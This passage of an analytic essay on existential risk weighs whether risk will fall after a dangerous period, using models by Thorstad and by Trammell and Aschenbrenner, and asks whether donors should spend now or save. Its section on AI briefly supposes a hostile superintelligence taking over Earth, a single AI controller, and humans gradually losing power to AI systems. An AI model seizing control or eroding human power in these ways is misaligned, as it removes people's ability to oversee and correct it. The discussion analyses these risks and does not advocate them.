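This is above zero only if *X* is finite, which requires risk to keep falling towards zero fast enough. If risk starts at 20% per century and halves every century, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for ever. If risk settles at any constant level above zero, however low, humanity has no chance of surviving for ever. Even the safe future in Thorstad's model therefore ends, after about 1/*r*′ centuries on average.

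For a state risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let δ depend on the level of technology. At a given level, people may know how to make nuclear weapons or deter their use, and how to make viruses or vaccines. For a transition risk, δ depends on how fast technology is developing, and falls to zero if development stops. Their two examples of this risk are a laboratory at the frontier of virus research and an AI whose effects are unknown until somebody builds it and immediate once they do.

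People can reduce the total danger from a state risk by leaving the dangerous state sooner. If a stage of technology carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 18% over 100 years and 9.5% over 50. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, stagnation is not safe if any risky technology already exists, though much of the literature on growth and existential risk assumes it is perfectly safe.

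In Thorstad's model, if existential risk is 20% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, ending the high-risk period one century early would be worth about 27 centuries of human existence. That is almost as much as making this century completely safe.

Hurrying does not help in the same way with a transition risk. If the hazard is proportional to the speed of development, the total risk of moving from one level of technology to another is the same at any speed, because a faster transition is shorter but more dangerous at each moment. Haste can increase the total risk if experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner nevertheless find that haste could raise or lower the total risk, since the prospect of faster growth may lead policymakers to spend more on safety.

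High risk raises a period's influence most when there is a single dangerous transition followed by safety. This is Thorstad's model with *N* = 1, so no later dangerous centuries reduce the value of cutting the risk.

A 20% risk per century for five centuries gives a total risk of 67%. If later risk is 0.1% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 8.3*v*. If a single transition carried the whole 67% risk, with the same later risk, a 10% cut in it would be worth 67*v*. Even a measure that cuts the risk by 10% in all five centuries is worth only about 43*v*, because some of the futures it saves in one century are lost in a later one. It lowers the total risk by 4.3 percentage points, while a 10% cut in the transition's risk lowers it by 6.7.

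A series of transitions raises the same problem as a long dangerous period. If every major technology carries its own 20% risk and ten of them remain, *N* counts technologies instead of centuries. Helping humanity through the next one then has about the same value as acting in the first of ten dangerous centuries. A transition may also lead into a new state risk, as the invention of nuclear weapons did, so we can't infer how safe people will be afterwards from the fact that a danger is a transition.

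A single transition may be unfavourable for *d* for the same reason that it is favourable for *S*. Ord told Fitch that people usually improve their institutions by trial and error, which is impossible when one failure would leave no chance to try again. With some state risks, people can gather evidence over time by tracking asteroids or studying crises in which nuclear war nearly broke out. A transition that happens once offers fewer chances to learn which precautions work.

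### The conditions and how they trade off

A dangerous period is highly influential if people can reduce the risk, the period is short, later risk is very low, and the future that follows is good. Only the first and last of these conditions are strictly necessary for efforts to reduce extinction risk to do any good. If nobody can reduce the risk, *d* is zero, and the efforts do no good however large the future is. If the future would be worth nothing, *S* is zero, and if it would be worse than nothing, preventing extinction does harm.

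The other factors are matters of degree. In the best case in Thorstad's table, there are two dangerous centuries, later risk is 0.01%, and a 10% cut in risk is worth 160*v*. The value falls to about 16*v* if people can cut the risk by only 1%, if later risk is 0.1%, or if each century after the danger is worth a tenth as much. A change in one of these three quantities can almost exactly offset a change in another. A later risk of 1% lowers the value by a factor of a hundred, but making each safe century a hundred times as good would restore nearly all of it.

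The length of the dangerous period is much harder to make up for, because its effect is exponential. At a risk of 20% per century, every ten extra dangerous centuries divide the crucial factor by about nine. For a 10% cut to be worth 160*v* at the start of a dangerous period of fifty centuries, the risk afterwards would have to be about two in a billion per century, which means humanity would have to expect about 45 billion years of existence if it reached safety.

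A measure that lasts through the whole danger can help if it is strong enough. If people could halve the risk from 20% to 10% in each of the fifty centuries, the chance of reaching safety would still be only about 0.5%. If they could cut it to 2%, the chance would be 36%. When the danger is long, people who want to affect what comes afterwards need a way to greatly reduce the risk for thousands of years or to end the danger early.

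Reducing risk can be a good use of money even if later risk is not low, as Todd's optimistic cost estimate shows. Low later risk matters most for the claim that even tiny reductions are worth a great deal. Suppose someone cuts a 20% risk this century by one billionth of its level. With the present population, this is worth about 800 years of life if the risk stays at 20% per century forever, but 1.6 million years if it falls to 0.01% per century from the next century on.

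For a period to be influential *because* its risk is high, two more things have to be true. A unit of resources must remove more risk when the risk is higher, and the risk must not be far above the level at which the remaining danger cancels that gain. If effort removes the same fraction of any risk, that level is close to 1/*N*. A period with risk above that level may still be influential, but it would be more influential if it were less dangerous.

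Very low later risk does not guarantee a good future, and it makes a bad future last longer. For example, the global totalitarian regime that Ord described to Fitch might be good at preventing extinction. Suppose that the safe future has a 60% chance of being worth *v* per century and a 40% chance of being worth −*v* per century. Its expected value is a fifth of that of a future certain to be good. Reducing later risk tenfold would multiply the good and the bad by the same factor, so the expected value would still be a fifth of that of a certainly good future with the same reduced risk.

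The conditions also have to hold in the same possible futures. Suppose that this is the only dangerous century, that a project has a 50% chance of removing one percentage point of risk and otherwise does nothing, and that later risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. If these uncertainties are independent, the project is worth about 2.5*v*. If the project works only when later risk will be low, it is worth 5*v*. This might be the case if both depend on governments being able to cooperate. If it works only when later risk will be high, it is worth 0.025*v*, which is 200 times less than 5*v*. That could happen if governments able to keep later risk low would also carry out the project themselves. Outside help would then make a difference only where governments were failing and would probably go on failing.

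## Whether risk will fall after a dangerous period

A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries and later risk is 0.01%, but only a tenth of a century if the danger never ends. People in a dangerous period therefore have far more influence if risk will soon fall.

People who think existential risk is high mostly blame new technology, which can give a small group the means to kill everybody. As *High risk, low reward* points out, future technology will probably be much more powerful than today's, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain what would reduce it. The main suggestions are that people will become wiser, that they will grow rich enough to pay for safety, that they will settle other planets, and that advanced AI will bring the dangers under control.

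### Growing wisdom

Sagan thought the underlying problem was that humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad replies that these trends are moderate and familiar, but the risk would have to fall enormously. Going from 20% to 0.01% per century means dividing the risk by 2,000.

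In his version, Ord compares humanity as a whole to a young person who has yet to acquire prudence, patience, compassion and other virtues. He thinks a civilisation could acquire them even if the average person stayed the same, because a group can have properties that its members lack.

Thorstad asks how much difference particular virtues could make, starting with unity. A government that cares only about its own citizens counts only their share of the loss from extinction. If they are 5% of the world's population, merging with the rest of the world would multiply the loss it counts by 20. For the two largest countries, with over 15% each, the factor is less than seven. Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most about 20 times as important to those in charge, which is far less than the pessimist needs.

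The gap between 20 and 2,000 is only a rough guide, because importance is not the same as risk. In the earlier model, where each doubling of spending halves the odds of catastrophe, spending 20 times as much would reduce a 20% risk to about 1.2%. Reducing it to 0.01% would take 2,500 times the original spending.

Thorstad's estimate also leaves out rivalry between countries. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argues that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend on war and dangerous technology, however rich they are. A united humanity would lose that motive for creating dangers, but the factor of twenty measures only its stronger motive for reducing them.

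Patience is Thorstad's other example. Some countries have used official commissioners or citizens' assemblies to represent future people. He accepts that such reforms help, but doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are. He also allows that several virtues together might be enough. If unity raised the effort twentyfold and patience raised it another hundredfold, the combined increase would be 2,000-fold, but nobody has given a detailed reason to expect gains that large.

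Ord suggests one way risk could be made to fall, which is a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed budget of existential risk. If the limit were 10% this century and halved every century afterwards, humanity would have about an 81% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The difficulty is enforcing it, as with any agreement between generations.

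### Growing wealth

People might reduce risk because they have become richer, even if they are no wiser. Some economists think that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to value clean air more than extra goods. They call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which he later rewrote with Trammell, applies the same idea to existential risk.

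In the draft, people can produce either consumption goods or safety goods, which range from pollution controls to secure laboratories. If *C* is total consumption and *H* is total safety, the hazard rate is

δ = *k* × *C*^ε × *H*^(−β),

where *k* is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. Doubling consumption then raises the risk by 32%, doubling safety lowers it by 19%, and doubling both raises it by 7%. A society that always devoted the same share of its resources to safety would become more dangerous as it grew.

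Aschenbrenner expects the share to rise, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1.5, someone who becomes four times as rich gets only half as much benefit from consuming 1% more. They still lose everything if they die, so they will give up more consumption to stay alive.

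His main result is that if γ is above 1 and consumption is only moderately more potent than safety, risk first rises and then falls towards zero fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. This happens however heavily people discount the distant future, as long as they divide their resources in the way that best serves their own preferences.

If consumption raises risk much more strongly than safety efforts reduce it, catastrophe is certain whatever people do. Aschenbrenner finds this "surprisingly possible". On a low estimate of the returns to research, an ε of 0.75 and a β just under 0.5 would be enough to make catastrophe certain. He sets the case aside partly because no intervention could then secure the long-run future. That may be a sensible way to decide what to work on, but it is not evidence that risk will fall.

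*High risk, low reward* calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but raises three objections. The first is that most pessimists blame existential risk on technology, not consumption. The second is that safety work may not make people safer. More workers cannot stop a large asteroid without new technology, and Ord thinks research into deflecting asteroids would be a bad idea because people could also use the technology to steer them towards Earth. The third is that real societies do not divide their resources optimally.

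The 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner answers the objection about technology by making risk depend on it directly:

δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β.

Here *A* is the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume, and *x* is the fraction of that amount it does consume. Society gives up the rest for safety, by spending on it or by banning dangerous products. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the risk, while halving *x* divides the risk by four. If technology doubles, society can therefore halve *x*, which keeps consumption the same and halves the risk.

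That possibility depends on β being larger than α. Otherwise, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. Thorstad's doubt about whether safety work produces safety therefore still applies to the new model, as a doubt about whether β is larger than α. If β is larger and policy is optimal, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely when γ is above 1, as most economic evidence suggests it is.

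In the simulation, risk starts at about 0.1% a year today and peaks roughly 25 years from now. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. But risk falls slowly after the peak. The long-run formula implies that it falls by about a third per century, so it would take about seven centuries to reach 1% per century and about eighteen to reach 0.01%.

In Thorstad's model, a 20% risk per century lasting eighteen centuries would leave humanity less than a 2% chance of reaching safety. A gradual decline in risk is much less deadly, because most of the danger comes early. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figures, the risk over the next hundred years is about 13%, and cutting it by a tenth would raise the chance of indefinite survival by about one percentage point. When risk falls gradually, the effect of present efforts depends on the total danger still to come,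 which may be modest even if the decline takes a very long time.

Whether risk falls therefore depends heavily on policy. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh that the Australian Treasury published, explains why societies spend too little on survival. Future people cannot vote or pay for their own protection. Each country benefits from other countries' precautions and would like them to bear the cost. Companies and governments profit from powerful new technology, while the benefits of making it safe go partly to their rivals.

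Leigh gives examples for and against the view that risk will fall. Richer societies have got better at detecting asteroids and monitoring volcanoes. But after outbreaks of SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries still entered the COVID pandemic short of protective equipment and tests. Leigh also cites a model by the economist Charles Jones. In some versions of it, spending 1% of world output a year on reducing AI risk would be justified even if future generations were given no weight. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020, roughly a ten-thousandth of that amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates safety spending as they define it, which includes the cost of regulation and of precautions against smaller disasters.

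Underinvestment need not stop risk from falling, but it can delay the fall disastrously. Suppose policymakers value the survival of civilisation at a twentieth of its worth to everyone, as they might if each cared only about a country with 5% of the world's people. In a rough calculation that uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's parameters but does not appear in their paper, serious safety measures then start about a century later, risk peaks at more than 1% a year, and the chance of indefinite survival falls from 65% to a few per cent. So a factor of twenty would make an enormous difference if growing wealth were already reducing risk, even though Thorstad thought it too small to end the danger.

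Policy could also fail altogether. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. Humanity may survive if technology grows slowly, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster. They conclude only that growth leads to earlier safety efforts to the extent that policy weighs consumption against safety sensibly, or eventually will. *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of the paper's earlier version, finds some common objections weak and others strong, and advises readers not to change their views much because of the paper.

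In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, that this rate may be limited if running experiments faster makes them more dangerous, but stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. This gives anyone who hopes to see risk fall a reason to prefer growth to stagnation, but it does not guarantee that growth will make the world safe.

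### Settling other planets

Parfit expected the critical period to last until people had settled beyond Earth, and Sagan wrote that every civilisation has to become spacefaring to survive. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that space settlement is humanity's only viable route to long-term survival. People on several planets, with different governments and cultures, would be much harder to wipe out at once.

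Settling several planets protects best against disasters that strike each planet separately. If an asteroid has a 1% chance of destroying each settlement, and the strikes are independent, the chance of losing all three of three settlements is one in a million. If a disaster with a 1% chance of happening would destroy all three at once, the chance of losing them all is still 1%.

Most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from causes that could spread beyond Earth. Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and the risk from climate change at one in 1,000. If settling space removed both entirely, his total of one in six would fall only from about 16.7% to 16.6%. Ord is not convinced that settling space would end the danger.

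A hostile superintelligence able to take over Earth would probably not leave a few colonists on Mars alone. Someone who released an engineered pathogen to kill everyone could try to send it to other planets too. A stable totalitarian regime might prevent settlement, or control the settlers from the start. Colonies that were already independent when such a regime arose would have a better chance of staying free, but only if the regime could not reach them.

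Distance between space settlements might eventually reduce risk. Ćirković notes that if nothing can travel faster than light, settlements many light years apart could have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading between them. Thorstad answers that this protection is many millennia away, which gives little support to arguments that need the dangerous period to be short. Some writers also think that space settlement would increase risk, for instance by leading to war between planets.

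### AI as the end of the danger

*High risk, low reward* mentions one further argument but does not assess it. AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad takes this possibility from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and says that answering the argument would involve too many conceptual and empirical questions about AI for one paper.

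The omission matters because this argument avoids several of his objections to the others. A single controller would have no rivals to fear and could not leave the work of reducing risk to others. It could guard against engineered pathogens as well as asteroids, and would not need thousands of years to spread between stars. If it arrived soon, humanity might face one dangerous transition followed by safety, the situation in which high risk most increases a period's influence.

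Suppose existential risk is 20% this century, including risk from AI. If humanity survives, a benevolent controller may keep risk at 0.01% per century from then on. Otherwise, risk stays at 20% per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 100*v* if the chance of such a controller is 50%, 20*v* if it is 10%, and 2*v* if it is 1%.

A controller that prevents extinction could still be terrible, like the totalitarian regime that Ord described to Fitch. If the 10% chance of a controller in the example were split equally between one that made every century good and one that made every century bad by the same amount, the two possibilities would cancel out, and the cut in risk would be worth only about 0.1*v*.

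Even a well-meaning controller might make the wrong priorities permanent. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what happens if an AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growing consumption increases existential risk. The AI may then underestimate the risk and never take the precautions that a richer society would choose in Aschenbrenner's model.

There may also be no single controller and no clear moment when the danger ends. Growiec and Prettner discuss the possibility that people gradually lose power to AI systems, without one decisive event. Leigh worries that competition between companies and countries rewards powerful AI more than safe AI. He also cites research suggesting that AI makes biological weapons easier to develop, because language models spread specialist knowledge and other tools help design more dangerous pathogens. AI can also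 help develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, so its effect on later risk depends partly on whether defences improve faster than weapons.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model does not imply that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, although the newsletter article *AI acceleration* presents the model under the heading "Why faster may be safer". In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is a main reason risk falls in the model. Their results are also ambiguous for transition risks such as AI.

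### How much credence is enough

None of these arguments shows that risk will fall to a very low level, but reducing risk can be extremely valuable even if such a fall is unlikely. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth to someone who is unsure how long the danger will last. They give some probability, or credence, to a danger that lasts two centuries, and the rest to a permanent risk of 20% per century.

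| Credence in a two-century danger | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1.7*v* | 16*v* |
| **1%** | 0.26*v* | 1.7*v* |
| **0.1%** | 0.12*v* | 0.26*v* |
| **1 in a million** | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Someone who is 90% sure the danger is permanent, and gives the other 10% to the most favourable case, should still value the cut at 16 centuries. The possibility of safety provides more than half of the value as long as they give it a probability above about one in 1,600.

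The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes this kind of reply to Thorstad, arguing that the time of perils hypothesis need not be established, or even probable, to affect what people should do. Even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. In a discussion of *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad, he complains that academic critics of longtermism pay too little attention to uncertainty about their own models, and he praises Tarsney for averaging over different rates of later catastrophe.

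Thorstad denies that the hypothesis deserves even a 1% probability without a strong argument. In a forum comment, he describes it as the claim that risk was moderate for a long time, has recently risen, will soon become almost unnoticeable, and will then stay that way forever. Few quantities in nature follow such a path. He thinks that if nobody had offered a reason to expect it, people might give it a probability below one in a million, or even one in a billion. At probabilities that low, the hypothesis adds almost nothing to the value of reducing risk.

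His description is stricter than the value requires, since safety does not have to last forever. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries, then 0.01% per century for a thousand centuries, and humanity then certainly dies out, a 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth about 15*v*.

A low prior probability also means little until we compare it with the alternatives. Someone who thinks risk is high now could think it has always been high, that it rose recently and will stay high, or that it rose recently and will fall. Risk can't always have been anywhere near 20% per century, because the chance of surviving the 3,000 centuries or so since *Homo sapiens* appeared would have been less than one in 10²⁹⁰. The other two views both involve a surprising recent rise, so that surprise doesn't count against a temporary rise in particular.

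It is harder to say whether risk will fall or stay high. If large changes in risk are rare, or if risk tends to rise with technology, it will probably stay high. But in everyday life, a sudden danger such as a gunshot or an infection usually either kills a person or passes, and hardly anybody faces a one in five chance of death repeatedly for a long time. Dangers from technology may not pass in the same way, because there is no obvious process that returns them to their old level. Even if the rise in risk is temporary, one that lasts fifty centuries would add almost as little to present influence as a permanent one. These comparisons make a credence of one in a billion look too confident, but they do not support any particular figure.

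The date when the danger will end can also be uncertain. Suppose each dangerous century that humanity survives brings a 1% chance that the danger ends and the risk falls to 0.01% per century. If humanity did not die out first, the danger would last 100 centuries on average. If the danger were certain to last exactly 100 centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth only 0.1*v*. With the uncertain ending, the same cut is worth about 9.7*v*, nearly all of it from the small chance that the danger ends within the next few centuries.

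These calculations assume a 20% risk this century in every scenario. Reducing that risk is less valuable if the worlds with a safe future are also the worlds where present risk is low. Suppose there is a 50% chance that civilisation is robust, with a 1% risk this century and 0.01% in each later century, and a 50% chance that it is fragile, with a 39% risk in every century. The average risk this century is still 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 10*v* in the robust world and 0.1*v* in the fragile one, or about 5*v* on average. Multiplying the average reduction in risk by the average value of survival would give 100*v*, which is twenty times too high because it combines the fragile world's high risk with the robust world's long future.

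Critics also object to choosing a credence merely because it seems too small to argue with. Asked why the figure shouldn't be 50%, *Extinction risk and longtermism* calls the chosen credence a subjective judgement. It is fairly confident that 0.5% is too low, and more open to the idea that even 5–10% is not high enough. But anyone can invent a scenario in which the fate of the future depends on some arbitrary act, and claim that it deserves 1% as well. Telling a reasonable 1% from an unreasonable one requires some evidence. For the time of perils, that evidence would have to come from mechanisms like those above, such as the effect of wealth on safety spending.

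A calculation that includes speculative good futures must also include speculative bad ones. If there is a 10% chance that a two-century danger is followed by a long and good future, and a 5% chance that it is followed by an equally long future that is just as bad, the value of the cut drops from 16*v* to about 8*v*. If the bad future is as likely as the good one, the value is close to zero. A small credence in a safe future is therefore enough to give the cut a high value only if good futures are more likely than equally long bad ones, or if the bad ones are less extreme.

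The argument may also rely on tiny probabilities. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for somebody's wallet. If the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the highest expected value, however unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) describes a mugger who makes the same kind of argument using research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

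Chappell responds to such cases by treating the huge stakes as a reason to give the promise a proportionately tiny probability. He finds the stakes of existential risk much more credible. The same rule could limit the weight given to claims about how safe the future will be. Suppose someone gives a 1% credence to a later risk of 0.1%, a 0.1% credence to a later risk of 0.01%, and so on, dividing the credence by ten each time the risk falls tenfold. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, each possibility adds the same amount, about 0.16*v*, to the value of a 10% cut. The safest futures then don't dominate the total, though it keeps growing as the person adds more possibilities. The total stays small if the credence falls faster than the risk, but if the credence falls more slowly, nearly all the value comes from the safest and least likely futures.

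How small the probabilities are also depends on who is acting. If the whole world could cut this century's risk from 20% to 18%, and there is a 10% chance of reaching safety after one more dangerous century, the effort has about a one in 625 chance of preventing an early extinction and securing a long future. People buy insurance against less likely events. A donor who cuts the risk by a trillionth of its level has only about a one in 60 trillion chance of doing so, and is much closer to Pascal's position.

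## Acting in a dangerous period or saving for a later one

Donors who want to reduce existential risk can invest their money instead of spending it this century, and leave it to people who share their aims and may be able to do more with it. But humanity may die out before anyone spends the money, and a higher risk now makes that more likely. High risk can therefore be a reason to act now even if the present is less influential than the period that would receive the money.

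### Extinction risk as a discount on saving

Trammell (2020) studies this choice in *Discounting for Patient Philanthropists*. In outline, the value today of a plan to spend an amount *x* in year *t* is

e^(−δ*t*) × influence in year *t* × *u*(*x*).

The function *u* accounts for diminishing returns to extra spending. Even a perfectly patient donor needs the discount rate, δ, because the later date may never arrive. MacAskill notes that the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in should be counted in δ rather than in a period's influence.

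Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in the first of two centuries and 10% in the second, and that humanity gains a future worth 1,000*v* if it survives both. A unit of resources lowers the risk by one percentage point in whichever century it is spent. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example ignores the value of the two centuries themselves.

- If people in the first century spend the unit, they raise the chance of surviving that century by 0.01. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving the next one, so the unit is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000*v* = 9*v*.
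- If people in the second century spend a unit, only their own century stands between humanity and safety, so it is worth 0.01 × 1,000*v* = 10*v*.
- If people in the first century save the unit for the second, there is only an 80% chance that anyone will be there to spend it. From where they stand, saving is worth 0.8 × 10*v* = 8*v*.

The second century is more influential than the first, but people in the first should spend the unit unless it would grow by more than an eighth if saved. The size of the future does not affect this choice, because doubling the 1,000*v* would double the value of both options.

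The table changes only the level of risk in the first century.

| Risk in the first century | Influence of the first century | Influence of the second century | Value of saving a unit, without growth | Growth needed for saving to match spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9*v* | 10*v* | 9.5*v* | none |
| 20% | 9*v* | 10*v* | 8*v* | 12.5% |
| 50% | 9*v* | 10*v* | 5*v* | 80% |
| 80% | 9*v* | 10*v* | 2*v* | 350% |

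Raising the risk from 5% to 20% leaves both centuries as influential as before. It makes spending now the better choice only because it makes saving worse.

Risk in the second century has the opposite effect. If it is 40% instead of 10%, a unit spent in the first century is worth only 6*v*, because 40% of the futures it rescues end in the second. Saving the unit is still worth 8*v*, so saving is better even if the savings don't grow. Its advantage is larger if a unit removes a fixed fraction of the risk instead of a fixed number of percentage points. A unit that removes a twentieth of any risk would take one point off the 20% risk and two points off the 40% risk, so saving it would be worth 16*v*.

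The forum post *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* objects that it is "pretty weird" for MacAskill to leave extinction risk out of influence just because Trammell's model puts it elsewhere. The objection has some force, because MacAskill says the probabilities in his definition are our own, and by our own probabilities the second century may never come. On that reading, the second century's influence is 8*v* and the first century is more influential. Both definitions lead to the same decision, as long as people count the extinction risk only once. Someone who lowered the second century's influence to 8*v* and then discounted it again for extinction would get 6.4*v* and undervalue saving.

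Mogensen's worry about the line between spending and investing also applies here. Mogensen imagines a case in which the good people can do by spending directly has risen throughout history, and the good they can do by investing has always equaled it. The rise in influence would then give nobody a reason to save. A donor has to compare spending with saving at the same date, which in the example means comparing 9*v* with 8*v* rather than with 10*v*.

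### What savings can earn

Money grows by an eighth over a century at a return of only 0.12% a year. Even if the risk this century were 80%, a return of 1.5% a year would be enough. MacAskill considers a return of 5% a year after inflation, at which money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the risk is 20% per century, there is a 64% chance that someone will be alive to spend the money. The expected gain is still about 11,000-fold, so extinction risk looks like a weak reason to spend it sooner.

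But money that grows 17,000-fold does not remove 17,000 times as much risk. In the two-century example, one unit invested at 5% a year becomes about 131 units by the second century, when only ten percentage points of risk are left to remove. Saving is still better than spending if the 131 units together remove more than 1.125 percentage points.

Saving might not do more good if other people have already paid for the cheap measures by the time the money is spent. Suppose the effect of extra spending is inversely proportional to the total that the world spends on reducing the danger. Spending now then does more good than saving if that total grows more than 117-fold over the century, or about 4.9% a year. That is a lot of growth, but from Ord's estimate of $100 million in 2020, it would bring annual spending to only about $12 billion, just over 0.01% of present world output. Donors who think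 the world will soon take existential risk seriously therefore have a reason to spend before it does.

Savings can also be lost if a government seizes the fund or later trustees stop sharing the founder's aims. If there is a 1% chance of this each year, only 37% of such funds last a century, and the saved unit in the example has to triple in value to match spending now. In the forum discussion of *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, one contributor argues that extinction matters much more than a change of aims, because people who survive will generally try to make life better anyway. Extinction is a much greater loss for humanity, but a 20% chance that trustees waste the money lowers the value of saving just as much as a 20% chance of extinction, since the money does no good in either case.

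### Whether interest makes up for the risk

Trammell has another reason to doubt that high risk favours spending now. In a podcast interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) about saving money to give away later, he argues that a risk of extinction that everybody knows about should raise interest rates. People who may not be alive next year want more in return for lending money, which is the impatience that Growiec and Prettner describe. A 1% yearly risk should add about one percentage point to the interest rate.

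A listener objected that if the risk of extinction is 1% a year, humanity has less than a 5% chance of surviving 300 years, so a fund meant to last that long would probably never do any good. Trammell replied in the comments on *Phil Trammell* (Pablo 2020), a forum page about the interview, that an extra percentage point of interest for 300 years makes the fund about 20 times as large. Multiplying that by the 4.9% chance that humanity survives to use it gives 0.97, so the expected value hardly changes.

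According to Trammell, interest makes up for the risk if the donor is paying for something other than reducing existential risk. It also makes up for the risk if the donor can reduce only the present period's risk and survivors will face a similar risk that they can reduce in the same way. He accepts that in other cases high risk may be a reason to spend more now.

The two-century example shows why the exceptions matter. If interest fully makes up for a 20% risk, savings grow by an extra quarter, and saving becomes worth 10*v* instead of 8*v*. The interest cancels the discount for extinction, so the choice depends on which century is more influential. In another case, the second century's risk is only 1%, and a unit removes a twentieth of any risk. Spending now is then worth 9.9*v*, but saving is worth only 0.5*v* even with the extra interest, because hardly any risk remains to remove. A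 danger that will soon pass is therefore a strong reason to act now, and in this case the present is more influential.

Another exception is a measure whose effect lasts. If a unit spent in the first century removes one percentage point of risk in both centuries, it raises the chance of surviving both from 72% to 73.71%, a gain of 17.1*v*. A saved unit would have to more than double to match that gain.

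Interest can make up for the risk only if lenders believe the risk is real. In a forum post updated in November 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, although the prospect of transformative AI in that time should have made them high. They concluded that either such AI was further off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Rates have changed since, but a donor who is right about a danger that lenders ignore still gets no extra interest for bearing it, and has more reason to spend early.

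Even when everyone recognises a danger, donations may do little to reduce it. Trammell doubts that they could have done much during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the outcome depended on presidents and other leaders. Someone who had saved up influence with those leaders could have used it then, while a rich foundation might have been unable to affect the outcome.

### How soon the danger comes

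In Trammell's view, the case for spending now depends on this year or this decade being special, not this century. Parfit's dangerous period lasts for a few centuries, and Trammell would still advise investing near the start of a 400-year danger, because a donor could spend far more in year 350. At 20% existential risk per century, humanity has about a 46% chance of surviving to year 350.

High risk can make a decade highly influential if the danger arrives within it. Suppose a single transition in ten years' time carries the whole 20% risk. Money invested at 5% a year would grow by only 63% before then, and afterwards it could no longer reduce that risk. A donor would have to weigh the extra money from waiting against leaving researchers and governments less time to use it well.

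In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) considers how much time such work needs. The main reason he gives for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant dangers less clearly, so they may work on the wrong danger, or try to deal with the right one in the wrong way. He thinks specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

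Better knowledge can outweigh a substantial risk of extinction. In MacAskill's example, a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right project now, while people later would have an 80% chance. Applying these chances to the two-century example, spending now is worth 0.6 × 9*v* = 5.4*v* and saving is worth 0.8 × 8*v* = 6.4*v*, so saving is better even without any growth. Spending now is better only if this century's risk is above 32.5%.

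Later people may also have different options. MacAskill imagines a donor whose best project is worth 1, and a future person whose best project is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5. The average is 1.25, so he says the donor should pass the resources on. If there is a 20% chance that humanity dies out first, the expected value of passing them on falls to 1, and the donor has no reason to prefer giving now or later.

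Some work has to start early, even if people would learn more by waiting. A builder cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before finishing the ninth, and Ord thinks deep research may also need many stages in a fixed order. He is unsure how many years of lead time this justifies. Suppose a unit spent on such work removes a full percentage point of risk if the work begins in the first century, but only a tenth of a point if it begins in the second. Starting early is then worth 8*v*, and saving the unit is worth 0.8*v*.

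Ord also favours early work that changes the direction of later efforts, improves the skills of the people involved, or increases their number. He suggests that one hour spent early on building a movement could produce a hundred extra hours of work later. By MacAskill's definition, recruiting more impartial altruists counts as investment, so a period can be an excellent time to do this without being especially influential. Extinction risk lowers the expected value of those hundred hours, as it does for money saved in a bank. But at a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving thirty years is about 94%, so the reduction over that time would be small.

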